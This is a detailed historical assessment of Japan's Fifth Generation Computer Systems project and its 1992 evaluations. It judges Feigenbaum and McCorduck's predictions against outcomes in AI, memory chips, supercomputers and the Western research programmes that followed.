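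Each rule in such a language begins with a test, called a guard. When several rules might apply, the machine checks their guards, chooses one rule that passes and discards the others. If a guard needs information that hasn't arrived yet, the process waits for it, so programmers avoid many of the timing errors that make parallel programs hard to write. By 1992 Clark agreed with Warren that better languages had become available, but he argued that no other kind of logic language could have done the job efficiently when ICOT had to choose.

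In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel (1992), a German researcher in automated reasoning, reported that the project's operating system, PIMOS, had about 133,000 lines of KL1. He wrote that most computer scientists had thought logic too slow for practical programming and unsuited to software such as operating systems, and that ICOT had proved them wrong on both counts.

PIMOS is good evidence that such a system could be written in logic and would run. Bibel also claimed that logic made programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude", which is much more doubtful. He based this on how much software ICOT had written in about two and a half years, not on a trial against another language. Clark believed that KL1 made parallel programming quicker, but he warned ICOT that outsiders would regard this as unproven. He wanted people who had neither developed the technology nor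 worked for ICOT under contract to repeat the experiment.

### The demonstrations

In 1992, ICOT showed applications in chip design, molecular biology, legal reasoning, natural language analysis and mathematical theorem proving. Theorem proving produced the most impressive result. Stickel (1992), who had spent nine months at the laboratory over three visits, described this work in *Report on ICOT*.

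Researchers at Argonne, an American national laboratory, had set some difficult theorems as a challenge for theorem-proving programs. ICOT's programmers first solved them by adding many special rules of thumb. They then solved them without these rules, but using more processors made the program only a little faster. Finally, they made its speed increase almost in proportion to the number of processors.

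Another version of ICOT's prover solved open problems in mathematics. It split each problem into cases. If either A or B had to be true, for example, it could explore A on one processor and B on another, with little communication between them. One open problem took three hours on a PIM with 256 processors. Stickel calculated that one of those processors alone would have taken a month.

This was real mathematical reasoning by machine, and only a few programs anywhere had solved an open problem. But Stickel called the program a "niche theorem prover" because its method suited only certain kinds of problem.

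The other demonstrations impressed people less. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought they were very good but wrote that researchers elsewhere had done similar things on more conventional computers. Hervé Gallaire had run a European laboratory that did similar research for the computer companies Bull, ICL and Siemens. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he said he had never believed that ICOT could carry out very significant parts of its "grand plan", but he had expected somebody to be using some of the technology by the end. He found little use by customers and apparently none so far by the manufacturers, which disappointed him because they had supplied so many of the engineers. He suggested a payroll program as an example of what ICOT should try next.

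### Ordinary workstations catch up

By 1992, a researcher who wanted to run Prolog no longer needed a PSI. Clark pointed out that the latest Prolog software ran at comparable speed on $5,000 workstations, which also came with all the other programs their users relied on.

The parallel machines had more of an advantage. Stickel thought their special processors ran KL1 faster than standard ones, and that no other available machine would have suited ICOT's work better. But he didn't expect such processors to stay competitive. Their makers have to recover the development cost from a small market, while sales of mass-market chips pay for continued improvements, even at tasks the chips suit badly.

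ICOT's special hardware also made it hard to share the software. MITI released the programs for free, but Furukawa acknowledged that the large ones still needed a PSI, a Multi-PSI or a PIM to run. ICOT worked on moving KL1 to ordinary Unix computers in a follow-on project from 1993 to 1995. Its researchers compared the workstation version with the PIMs in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994).

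### What the visitors and the newspapers concluded

Much of the detailed praise for the project comes from a workshop ICOT organised during the Tokyo conference. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 participants from overseas. They met behind closed doors on the evening of 3 June, with Fuchi as chairman, and ten of them each had ten minutes to give their views. In *Preface*, Uchida and Fuchi wrote that they had asked researchers from abroad who had worked with ICOT for their opinions. Other people sent reports afterwards.

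These evaluators were well informed but hardly independent. Clark said openly that he had a "vested interest" and that he probably owed his professorship to the excitement over the project. Bibel admitted that people might consider him biased. Their praise should therefore be discounted somewhat, unlike their criticisms, which were often the same as Feigenbaum's. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the project's vision a great success and its lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

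Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought its best product was a generation of computer scientists. Engineers from rival companies had worked together, used electronic mail and published abroad, and an unusual number had earned doctorates. Several then left the companies that had lent them, although large Japanese firms expected staff to stay for life. Treleaven called the project a "major success", largely because it had changed how Japan and Europe organised research. These benefits were real, but they were not the ones Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted.

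In 1989, ICOT showed American reporters a 16-processor machine the size of two refrigerators at Argonne, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut*. A 64-processor version existed, but the Japanese said it was too heavy to bring. The machine could not talk, and the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they originally expected. Fuchi said the main goal was now parallel processing and its programming rather than understanding language, and that by this measure progress had been "very satisfactory".

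Chris Mead, who edited a newsletter on Japanese technology, told the paper that 64 processors was "quite a step down from 1,000". The comparison was a little unfair because, as Ewing Lusk of Argonne pointed out, the machine came from the intermediate stage. Lusk thought the project was "pretty much on track". It was on track if judged as a laboratory working on parallel logic programming, and the later PIM/p had eight times as many processors.

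On 5 June 1992, two days after ICOT's workshop, The New York Times published the harshest verdict on the project, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". The article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its ambitious goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. According to the article, ICOT's path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction.

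Fuchi remarked that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now criticised it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". He had some reason to feel unfairly treated, because he had been playing down those goals since 1983, but he had also helped to draw up the plan that contained them.

The newspaper and the evaluators agreed on most of the facts but differed over what kind of project it was. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, blamed much of the difficulty on confusion over whether ICOT was doing basic research or advanced development. A machine that nobody wants to buy is a failure by the standards of development, but a research laboratory can still learn a great deal from building it. Bibel, judging the project as a scientist, called it an outstanding success, but he granted that an economist would have to call it a "total failure" for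 the time being because its economic impact was "probably close to zero".

### Claim 1: the project would largely meet its goals in ten years

The project partly fulfilled this claim. The fairest criterion is the goals MITI published in 1981, because Feigenbaum and McCorduck were endorsing that plan. ICOT reached the lower end of the speed range and built a complete parallel system with its own language and operating system. It met these difficult goals more or less on time.

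The project did much worse on the intelligent functions that were supposed to run on this system. Even Treleaven conceded some of the plan's estimates for breakthroughs in speech were too ambitious. Bibel believed ICOT had met all its core milestones and only dropped "some less central topics" for good reasons. It may have looked that way to a specialist in logic, but speech and language were a large part of what the 1981 plan promised and why it became famous abroad.

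The best argument for a more favorable verdict is that Fuchi's narrower project was the real one. Tärnlund evaluated the project against Fuchi's practical research plan rather than the wider vision, and on that basis ICOT more than met its target. This is a good way to judge Fuchi, but it does not vindicate Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who told readers to expect the wider project. They also expected its success to give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over other countries, which is hard to reconcile with an economic impact close to zero.

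### Claim 2: knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s

This one was not met. To "dominate", programs built from specialists' knowledge would have to make up most important new software, or at least a very large share of it, and nothing like that had happened by the early 1990s. Stevens, who worked at Argonne and had collaborated with ICOT, considered whether the world was likely to adopt knowledge-based systems as a major alternative to emerging software methods, and answered "probably no" even for non-numerical work. He also doubted that people would find them so much easier to use that they would switch from conventional systems.

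The market for specialised AI computers had done badly too. Clark wrote in 1992 that machines built to run Lisp had failed because the language ran as fast, or nearly as fast, on general-purpose computers. He thought the PSI had no market for the same reason. This also refutes Feigenbaum and McCorduck's version of the claim, that Japan would turn the intelligent machine into a mass-market product.

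In February 1994, Feigenbaum reported that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and built them into their industrial operations. The Stanford University News Service gave the example of Sekisui, which estimated its savings at about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum saw few barriers to the technology in Japan, where companies "just do it without endless analysis and discussion".

The evidence from Feigenbaum's panel supports a weaker claim, that knowledge engineering would become a useful industrial tool, and by that standard the forecast was right. But the panel was looking for expert systems, so it naturally found companies that used them, and a few successful cases are weak evidence about computing as a whole. Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC was more cautious. He wrote, in an account that Kahaner also passed on, that companies were trying out expert systems, but that observers doubted AI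 could spread much further because nobody had established good methods for developing it. ICOT and JIPDEC had set up a joint AI centre in 1986 to work on this problem, which was much the same one that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected the project to eliminate.

### Claim 3: the machines would reason and would understand speech and text

This claim was not met, because ICOT's machines could not deal with ordinary speech and writing outside a narrow demonstration. That ability is the criterion used here for understanding, which is the harder and more important part of the claim. Reasoning is the easy part, since expert systems were already drawing inferences before the project began.

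ICOT's researchers designed a logic language for representing the meaning of sentences and used it to build DUALS, an experimental system for understanding text. Warren found the work on language analysis innovative as an example of parallel computing, but it fell far short of the prediction on the book's jacket. None of the foreign evaluators credited the project with anything close to that, and Stickel wrote that ICOT had "certainly failed to solve 'the AI problem'". He added that nobody else had solved it either, which is a fair defence of ICOT's researchers but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

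The theorem prover is the strongest evidence for counting the claim as partly met. It could draw conclusions that no human had yet reached, at least in a small area of mathematics, and the parallel hardware cut the wait from a month to three hours. But people had first stated those problems in an exact form that the program could use, and ordinary speech and writing don't come in that form.

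## Did Japan take the lead in AI or in computing?

Japan did not take the lead in AI or in computing as a whole, though by the early 1990s Japanese companies used expert systems about as well as American companies did. Japan overtook the United States in memory chips during the 1980s, and for much of the mid-1990s the world's fastest supercomputer was Japanese. Western worries in 1983 about Japanese hardware were therefore better founded than worries about Japanese AI.

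The last three of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's six claims were that Japan would lead the knowledge industry and so dominate world industry, that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a comparable effort, and that it could lose vital military technology.

### Feigenbaum's panel compares the two countries

The most direct comparison in AI comes from a panel that Feigenbaum chaired. The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center, based at Loyola College in Maryland, organised the study, and the National Science Foundation and DARPA paid for it. The panel made 19 site visits in March 1992 and drew on other contacts with Japanese organisations before and after the trip. It sent a draft to its hosts for review and published the final report in May 1993. The report covered knowledge-based systems, essentially expert systems, so it is of limited use for judging speech recognition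 or robots.

Feigenbaum presented the conclusions at a scientific meeting in February 1994. The table is based on Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.*

| Area | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| Basic research | The United States was ahead in quality and quantity. |
| Applied research and development | The two countries did about the same amount, but Japan's was better. |
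| Expert systems in use | The two were level, and Japan's number was growing faster. |
| Combining expert systems with other software | Japan was ahead. |
| Use in consumer products | Japan was ahead. |
| Support for companies developing new systems | Japan was ahead. |

The panel compared the number of expert systems in use relative to the size of each economy. Japan's economy was considerably smaller than that of the United States, so Japan still had fewer systems in total.

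Feigenbaum thought Japan was "good and getting better" at applications, while the United States was "good but getting worse". One reason he gave was that Hitachi, Fujitsu and other large Japanese computer companies sold expert-system software and helped customers use it. The big American computer makers mostly left both to small software firms.

The panel had some reason to stress Japan's strengths. Its members were American specialists in the field, and the agencies that paid for the study also paid for American AI research, which would benefit from a foreign rival. The hosts' review probably caught factual errors but may also have softened some criticism. The finding that America still led in basic research is more convincing because it went against Feigenbaum's own warning in 1983 that the country was squandering its lead.

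### What Japanese companies did with expert systems

David Kahaner, a mathematician at the US Office of Naval Research's Asian Office, joined many of the panel's visits. He described Hitachi's work in the office's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992). The company's main product was ES/KERNEL, a tool customers used to build their own expert systems, and it had sold more than 4,000 copies in Japan.

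One customer's system helped plan tunnels. An engineer entered the route, diameter, soil quality and amount of groundwater, and the program worked out the best cutter shape and how to position the boring machine. It had 850 rules and took about 60 person-months and $500,000 to build. Other systems scheduled steel production, checked old people's eligibility for nursing homes and put together share portfolios.

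This was useful industrial AI, but it owed little to the Fifth Generation project's technology. Hitachi was one of ICOT's backers, yet it wrote ES/KERNEL in C, a conventional programming language. The tunnel planner had 850 rules, far fewer than the 10,000 MITI had planned for each of its advisory programs.

Setsuo Ohsuga, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the visitors that Japanese expert systems were still fairly small, though industry was adopting them quickly. Hitachi said that only advanced firms were developing them, and only in limited areas. Kahaner thought the United States was much the same. Smaller companies there had not taken up the technology either, and scheduling was the most important use in both countries, followed by diagnosis.

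Tool sales also overstate how many systems were in use. Tech Monitor reported a survey by the newsletter *Nikkei AI* of 160 companies that were running or developing expert systems. The companies had 332 systems in use, up from 250 a year earlier. Their biggest complaints were that many tools were full of bugs and had poor user interfaces.

### The American share of the AI market

The US Commerce Department's Office of Industrial Resource Administration looked at AI more broadly in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Using 1993 figures, it estimated the world market at about $900 million and the American share at over 60 percent. It concluded that the United States led in nearly all aspects of AI, largely because the Defense Department had supported the field for more than 30 years.

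The clearest exception was fuzzy logic, which lets a machine work with degrees, such as "fairly warm", instead of a strict yes or no. Japanese companies put it into camcorders, lifts and washing machines, and by 1993, three decades after an American invented it, Japan led the world in nearly every aspect of it. Direct sales were tiny, at about $6 million a year for North American vendors, but that figure excludes the value of products that used fuzzy logic.

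The Commerce Department also asked 34 American companies and 22 universities where the United States stood. Only five of the 56 said that it was leading and that its lead was not shrinking. Thirty said that its lead was shrinking and that it was already behind in some areas. Some university respondents thought it was behind in designing computers that could "reason" over large volumes of data, a goal close to ICOT's.

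The survey could not show how many respondents thought Japan was ahead overall, because all five positions in the department's summary table had the United States either leading or losing a lead. The answers also need some caution because the respondents depended on public money while the defence budget was shrinking. Universities got about 80 percent of their research funding from the federal government, and AI companies about 75 percent. The market estimate is probably better evidence of who was ahead in 1993, and the survey is probably better evidence of where people thought things were going.

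### Memory chips

The alarm about memory chips was justified, and the Americans' position worsened for several years. These chips were DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), the standard working memory of a computer. The 64K chip of 1981 was one generation of DRAM.

| Period | What the figure covers | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | The 64K DRAM | 70% |
| Mid-1980s | DRAM production, in the 256K generation | 90% |
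| 1987 | Sales of all DRAMs | nearly 80% |
| 1991 | Sales of all DRAMs | 57% |

The 90 percent figure comes from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances*. The 1987 and 1991 figures come from the market research firm Dataquest, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. The first two rows describe Japan's position in the newest chips of their day, while the last two cover every DRAM sold, so the drop from 90 to 80 percent may not be a real decline, but the drop after 1987 is.

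In their history of the world chip industry, the economists Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) called 1985 the darkest year for American makers of integrated circuits. The American industry laid off record numbers of people, and most of its firms, including Intel, gave up making DRAMs. Japanese chips were better made. In the early 1980s, their defect rate was probably between a tenth and a half of the American rate.

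South Korea did more than the United States to end Japanese dominance of this market. South Korea's share rose from 3 percent in 1987 to nearly 19 percent in 1991, a gain equal to about two-thirds of the share Japan lost. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips. One of its leading engineers, Chin Dae-Je, had come from IBM, which gave him a two-month bonus when he left in 1987. He told the Los Angeles Times that IBM wanted a strong competitor "to break the Japanese monopoly in memory chips".

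The United States recovered in other kinds of chips. In 1993 it moved back ahead of Japan in total semiconductor production, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

### Microprocessors, personal computers and software

In the mid-1980s many people predicted that Japan would go on from memory chips to dominate other kinds, including the microprocessor, which carries out a computer's instructions. This was plausible because a company that makes DRAMs by the million gets a lot of manufacturing practice. Most American chip makers feared that without this practice they would fall behind in everything else.

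Langlois and Steinmueller explained why the fear proved groundless. As personal computers spread, microprocessors sold in large enough numbers to provide the same manufacturing practice. American factories also narrowed Japan's lead in the share of chips that were usable. Between 1986 and 1991, the American share rose from 60 to 84 percent, while the Japanese share rose from 75 to 93 percent.

But Langlois and Steinmueller thought the kind of product mattered more than the factories. After leaving the DRAM market, American firms concentrated on chips that were hard to design and earned higher margins, and demand moved in the firms' favour.

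Personal computers created much of that demand, and Japan did badly in them. Its large electronics companies each sold their own incompatible machines. The many specialised firms in the American industry shared common standards, so they could combine one another's parts and release new models faster. Japanese computer makers lost much of their world market share. The standard personal computer depended on two American companies, Intel for the processor design and Microsoft for the operating system.

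In 1986, soon after America's worst year in chips, outside experts still rated it well ahead in high technology. *Fortune* published their scores that October, and the National Academies reproduced them. For computers, chips and factory automation combined, the United States got 9.9, Japan 7.3 and Western Europe 4.4. Japan came first only in optoelectronics (technology that combines electronics with light, as in fibre-optic cables), with 9.5 to America's 7.8.

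These were opinions, and the first category was so broad that it could hide Japan's lead in memory chips. But the experts were right not to treat memory chips as all of computing.

### The fastest machines in the world

In 1984 American companies had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers outside the communist countries, by *Physics Today*'s count. Ten years later the fastest computer was often not made by an American company.

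The evidence comes from the TOP500, which has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since June 1993 by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. An American machine headed the first list. Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel replaced it in November 1993, and Japanese machines came first on six of the seven lists from then until the end of 1996. An American machine took first place again in June 1997. Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory owned the Numerical Wind Tunnel and used it to simulate airflow, as NASA had wanted to do with a faster American machine.

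Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) wrote in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* that for 60 years the fastest supercomputers came "almost exclusively" from the United States. This overstates American dominance in the mid-1990s, and Japan took first place again in 2002 with NEC's Earth Simulator. The machine cost about $500 million, including the building that housed it, and renewed American worries about losing the lead.

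The Lax panel's warning about American dominance of the supercomputer market was therefore reasonable, though first place on a list does not measure market share. The forecast that Japanese firms would overwhelm the American supercomputer industry was less accurate. Several American manufacturers did disappear, but Reed and colleagues attribute this mainly to high development costs, small markets and cheap microprocessors.

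Ordinary processors had become so fast, and mass production had made them so cheap, that custom-built supercomputers could hardly compete. Only 65 of the 500 machines on the first list used an Intel processor. By November 2021, 96 percent used processors from Intel or its American rival AMD. Japan had caught up in custom supercomputers just as the market was moving towards mass-produced processors, where the United States was strongest. NEC and Fujitsu kept building custom machines, but even the Earth Simulator's software technology came mostly from abroad.

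### Claim 4: Japan would lead the knowledge industry and so dominate world industry

Japan did not take the lead in AI. The United States had most of the world's AI market in 1993 and did better basic research. Japan led in applied research, fuzzy logic and support for users, but not in the industry as a whole.

The second half of the claim is also wrong, because the knowledge industry was far too small to make any country dominant. The whole AI market was worth about $900 million in 1993, while the DRAM market alone was worth $7 billion in 1991. Much of AI's value arguably came from making other industries more productive, and Sekisui and the steel companies did save money that way. But nobody has shown that such savings gave Japan an advantage over its competitors, and American companies were using expert systems too.

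If Japan had become the world's leading industrial power in these years, it would much more likely have been because of its cars, electronics and memory chips than its AI.

### Claim 5: the United States would fall behind in computing without a comparable effort

The United States stayed ahead in computing as a whole. It fell behind in memory chips and, for a few years, in the fastest supercomputers, but kept its lead in microprocessors, personal computers and software. The United States also started large programmes of its own, so its lead neither confirms nor refutes the claim that it would fall behind without them.

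Statistics could make the American position look worse than it was. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-technology industries, and new councils and commissions followed. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) points out that the department had counted whole industries, so its figures included ordinary scales and cash registers as well as computers. When analysts counted only high-technology products, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

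Japan did better in some broader comparisons. The Council on Competitiveness, an American group that studies the country's economic position, cited studies in which Japan had drawn level with the United States overall in many key technologies. It also noted that Japan spent 50 percent more than the United States on civilian research as a share of national income. Americans had good reason to think Japan was catching up in technology, but that does not mean it was about to overtake them in computing.

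### Claim 6: vital military technology could slip away

For AI, this fear proved unfounded. The Commerce Department described the Pentagon as by far the largest single user of AI in the world. The Pentagon was also the main funder of American AI research, at about $125 million a year. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the military used an AI program called DART to schedule the movement of troops, vehicles and supplies from Europe to Saudi Arabia. The department reported that DART had more than repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. That claim is hard to check and came from a report that argued for more funding, but the United States plainly had the technology.

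The fear was better founded for components. In 1990 the Defense Department listed twenty technologies as critical to the long-term superiority of American weapons. Ding and Dafoe noted that the department identified five groups of technologies in which Japanese firms were ahead. The Pentagon itself therefore thought Japan led in some militarily important fields, though this is not evidence of how many Japanese parts were in American weapons.

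Ding and Dafoe also explained that such a lead becomes dangerous when a country needs a steady supply of something that has few substitutes and comes from only a few foreign sources that could cut it off. They counted chips as an example from 1980 onwards, since aircraft, radar and electronic warfare depend on them and few factories can make the most advanced ones.

Memory chips nearly fit this description in 1987, when Japan had nearly 80 percent of DRAM sales. Any large buyer, including a weapons manufacturer, would have found it hard to avoid Japanese suppliers. The risk fell as Korean companies entered the market. Japan was also an American ally and earned a great deal from selling chips, so it had little reason to stop selling them.

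American officials nonetheless took Japanese control of chip making seriously. When Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild, one of the oldest Silicon Valley chip makers, the US government threatened to block the sale, and an American company bought it instead. Fairchild already belonged to a French company, Schlumberger, so the officials seem to have been worried about Japanese ownership in particular rather than foreign ownership in general.

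Claim 6 was therefore partly right, since Japan took the lead in some components. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck were writing about AI and the intelligent weapons it would make possible, and America stayed ahead in both.

### Did success in chips make the AI claims more believable?

Japan's success in memory chips almost certainly made the wider alarm seem justified. As Gaines noticed, Japan's industrial record had already made its plans credible. Someone who read Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* in 1983 and saw American firms abandon DRAMs two years later could easily conclude that the book was being proved right, although ICOT had nothing to do with Japan's success in DRAMs.

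Japan's success in memory chips was much weaker evidence that it would lead in AI than that it would lead in microprocessors. Microprocessors are far closer to memory chips than AI is, and many of the same companies and factories made both, yet the prediction that Japan's success would carry over to microprocessors turned out to be wrong.

Japan's record in chips was a better guide to what it would do with AI that already worked. Japanese companies developed and sold fuzzy logic much as they had earlier American inventions, and they were good at putting expert systems to use in steelworks and on building sites. A prediction in 1983 that Japan would do this, and no more, would have been about right.

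## What did the West do in response, and did that keep Japan from leading?

Between 1982 and 1984, American companies, the Pentagon, the British government and the European Community each started a large research programme in computing. The usual explanation is that they were responding to Japan. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as programmes that "emerged as a response" to the Fifth Generation project. A defender of the alarm can go further and argue that Japan failed to take the lead because the West acted in time.

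Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the Pentagon's programme, based on interviews and archives. The American budgets below come from this book, and the European ones come from Garvey.

| Programme | Who ran it | Years | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | A consortium of American companies | 1982–2000 | About $300 million in its first eight years of research |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–93 | About $1 billion |
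| Alvey | The British government | 1984–90 | About $500 million |
| ESPRIT | The European Community | From 1984 | About $1.5 billion over five years |

Together, the Western programmes come to about $3.3 billion, roughly eight times what the Japanese government spent on the Fifth Generation project. The comparison is rough because the Western programmes also paid for work on chips, software engineering and other subjects that ICOT did not pursue.

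### MCC and the antitrust law

Michael Dertouzos of MIT recalled that when he learned of the Fifth Generation plan, he "got on the horn and started screaming". He wrote to the presidents of American computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982, where they agreed to form MCC. They chartered it that August, chose Austin as its site in May 1983 and had research under way late that year, according to Lundstrom's *An overview of MCC and its Research*.

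In Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, Norris gave his reason as "to better compete with the Japanese, principally". The companies were very reluctant to share information with one another, and he recruited them by reminding them of the Fifth Generation plan. Competition from Japan was therefore a major reason MCC was formed. But its members were worried about Japanese chips at least as much as Japanese AI. MCC began with four research areas: chip packaging, computer-aided design, software and computer architecture. AI was only one part of the architecture work.

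Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book cannot have prompted MCC. Garvey wrote that the United States responded "within months" of the book with MCC and Strategic Computing, but MCC's founders had chartered it the year before the book came out. Feigenbaum's lectures may have had some influence, since he was already giving them around the country by spring 1982.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced what joint research ventures would owe if they lost an antitrust suit, from the usual three times the damage to the damage itself. IBM and AT&T had declined to join MCC in 1982, and one writer whom Roland and Shiman cite believed recent Justice Department investigations had made them "gun shy". Between 1984 and 1991, more than 173 research consortia registered under the new rules.

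MCC opened in September 1983, before Congress changed the antitrust laws, so the change made an existing venture safer. It was not needed to accommodate MCC's birth, as Texas Monthly had written it was. The companies that lobbied for the change used Japan as their main argument, though they would have welcomed lower damages anyway.

### Where Strategic Computing came from

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for research well before MITI announced its plan. In the mid-1970s, an earlier DARPA director had kept the office's budget flat and cut basic research in AI. Kahn took over in 1979 on condition that the budget would grow, and it reached $82 million by 1982. He wanted the increase because he believed that the country with the best computers would gain enormous economic and military benefits, and because he thought that chips, parallel machines and AI were all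 ready for major advances. According to Roland and Shiman, MITI's plan became a third reason only in October 1981.

Kahn took his idea to Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, that same autumn. Cooper thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation, to overcome their language barrier, and he came to believe their project posed no major threat to the United States. But he saw how useful it would be for getting new money from Congress.

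The official reasons for the programme changed from draft to draft. In September 1982, Kahn proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In his draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the foreign rival. DARPA published the final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), on 28 October, with an estimated cost of about $600 million over the first five years. DARPA argued that new advances in AI and chips offered an opportunity, and that American forces needed more adaptable computers to hold off larger armies. The plan's executive summary does not mention Japan.

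Some Japanese influence is still visible in the technical goals. Kahn's May draft called for logic machines that would perform 100 million inferences a second by 1990, the low end of ICOT's target range. He appears to have borrowed the figure, though he may have reached it independently.

Cooper emphasized Japan much more in private conversations with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. He and Kahn came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Roland and Shiman concluded that the Japanese threat did more than anything else to sell the programme in Congress, although it was the argument Kahn and Cooper believed least.

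Kahn would therefore probably have asked for a bigger programme even if the Fifth Generation project had never existed. His timing was also good, because the Reagan administration was rapidly increasing military spending. The Japanese project helped him get the money and may have increased the amount.

### Did the book have "a huge influence"?

In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, Feigenbaum said that *The Fifth Generation* had "a huge influence" in getting Strategic Computing started, because it "got congressional staffs behind that". He recalled that Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico came with his staff to ask whether the Japanese were a real problem and whether the United States was falling behind. He claimed less influence over MCC, saying he could not take credit for the entire current of activity.

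Roland and Shiman largely agree about Congress. They wrote that Feigenbaum's book caused much of the alarm there, and that legislators embraced him as a prophet while many computer scientists derided him as "chicken little". Testifying before a House committee, Feigenbaum recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan and compared it to MITI.

Congressional alarm came from Japan's success in other industries as well as from the book. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the programme's first year, and Battista recommended substantially more. He cited what Japan had done to American carmakers and was doing to chip companies in Silicon Valley.

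It is therefore fair to say that the book had a "huge influence" on Congress's vote that December to fund the programme, but not on the programme's origins, since Kahn had written his first proposal before the book appeared.

Feigenbaum nevertheless disliked Roland and Shiman's history. He said it did not do justice to "the deep insights of Bob's plan" and called it the work of "a historian with an agenda". He thought the agenda was to show that Kahn was looking after his friends in the research community and had no larger vision.

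He had some grounds for complaint. Roland and Shiman open their first chapter by stating that Kahn conceived the programme as "a source of patronage for his professional family". The rest of their account is much kinder to him, describing his faith in computing at length and calling him a man of vision. They also had evidence that DARPA was close to the people it paid. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, boasted of Kahn's office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

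Feigenbaum belonged to that professional circle. DARPA had funded his laboratory for years, and some of the money from Strategic Computing went to his research. He may still be right about Kahn's insight, but he was defending a friend and patron. His objection also concerns Kahn's motives, so it doesn't challenge Roland and Shiman's account of how Cooper used Japan.

John Alic reviewed their history of the programme in *Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought it was a careful account, little harmed by a few errors. One was the claim that Reagan almost doubled defence spending in his first year, when it actually rose by 18 percent.

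### Alvey and ESPRIT

Japan's influence is clearest in Britain, where the Alvey programme grew directly out of the mission to MITI's 1981 conference. The programme's general purpose, however, was to revive a British industry already in decline. Its four main fields were AI, advanced chips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers.

Garvey's argument that the size of Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, is doubtful. His source for ESPRIT's budget is a magazine article from November 1983, and DARPA had issued its final plan only at the end of October. Europeans could have heard about the American programme earlier, since Cooper was already discussing it with Congress in April. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck, writing before then, had complained that Europeans were drawing up plans while Washington had none.

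ESPRIT's supporters had reasons to back it that did not depend on ICOT. In *Fortune*'s 1986 scores, Western Europe was well behind both Japan and the United States in computers and chips, so a programme to help European companies catch up would have made sense even if MITI had never mentioned AI. The Japanese announcement probably made it more urgent.

### How the programmes did in AI

Strategic Computing had the most ambitious AI goals of the four. DARPA planned an unmanned vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. The vehicle was supposed to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way around obstacles, scout a target and report back. It would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, while existing systems had about 2,000.

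DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The vehicle's vision software could not consistently turn sensor data into a coherent picture of its surroundings. The programme's expert-system researchers failed to build a single general system that could combine several ways of reasoning. The navy, however, did get two useful expert systems for planning and analysis. Research on speech recognition and ordinary language met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan, even though ICOT did poorly in the same areas.

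Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised". By the early 1990s, DARPA had quietly moved its main effort to supercomputers for numerical work. Alic thought it would still be misleading to call the whole programme a failure, because its aims were so varied and complex technologies take decades to mature. That is a sensible caution about a billion dollars' worth of research, but the programme still missed its declared goal of machine intelligence.

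MCC had similar trouble. In August 1985 it delivered its first product for member companies, an expert-system building tool called Proteus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs*. Between 1985 and 1988, MCC wrote 70 percent of its chip-design programs in Lisp, but none of the member companies ever adopted the language. ICOT had made much the same mistake with its own unusual language.

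The two laboratories ended up staffed in opposite ways, although MCC had also planned to borrow researchers from its members, who would later take the results back to their companies. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran MCC, thought the companies were offering people they could spare, so he hired about 90 percent of his researchers from outside. This got him better scientists but left fewer people in the companies who understood or wanted their work. A Honeywell executive complained to Texas Monthly that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years "and didn't get anything for it".

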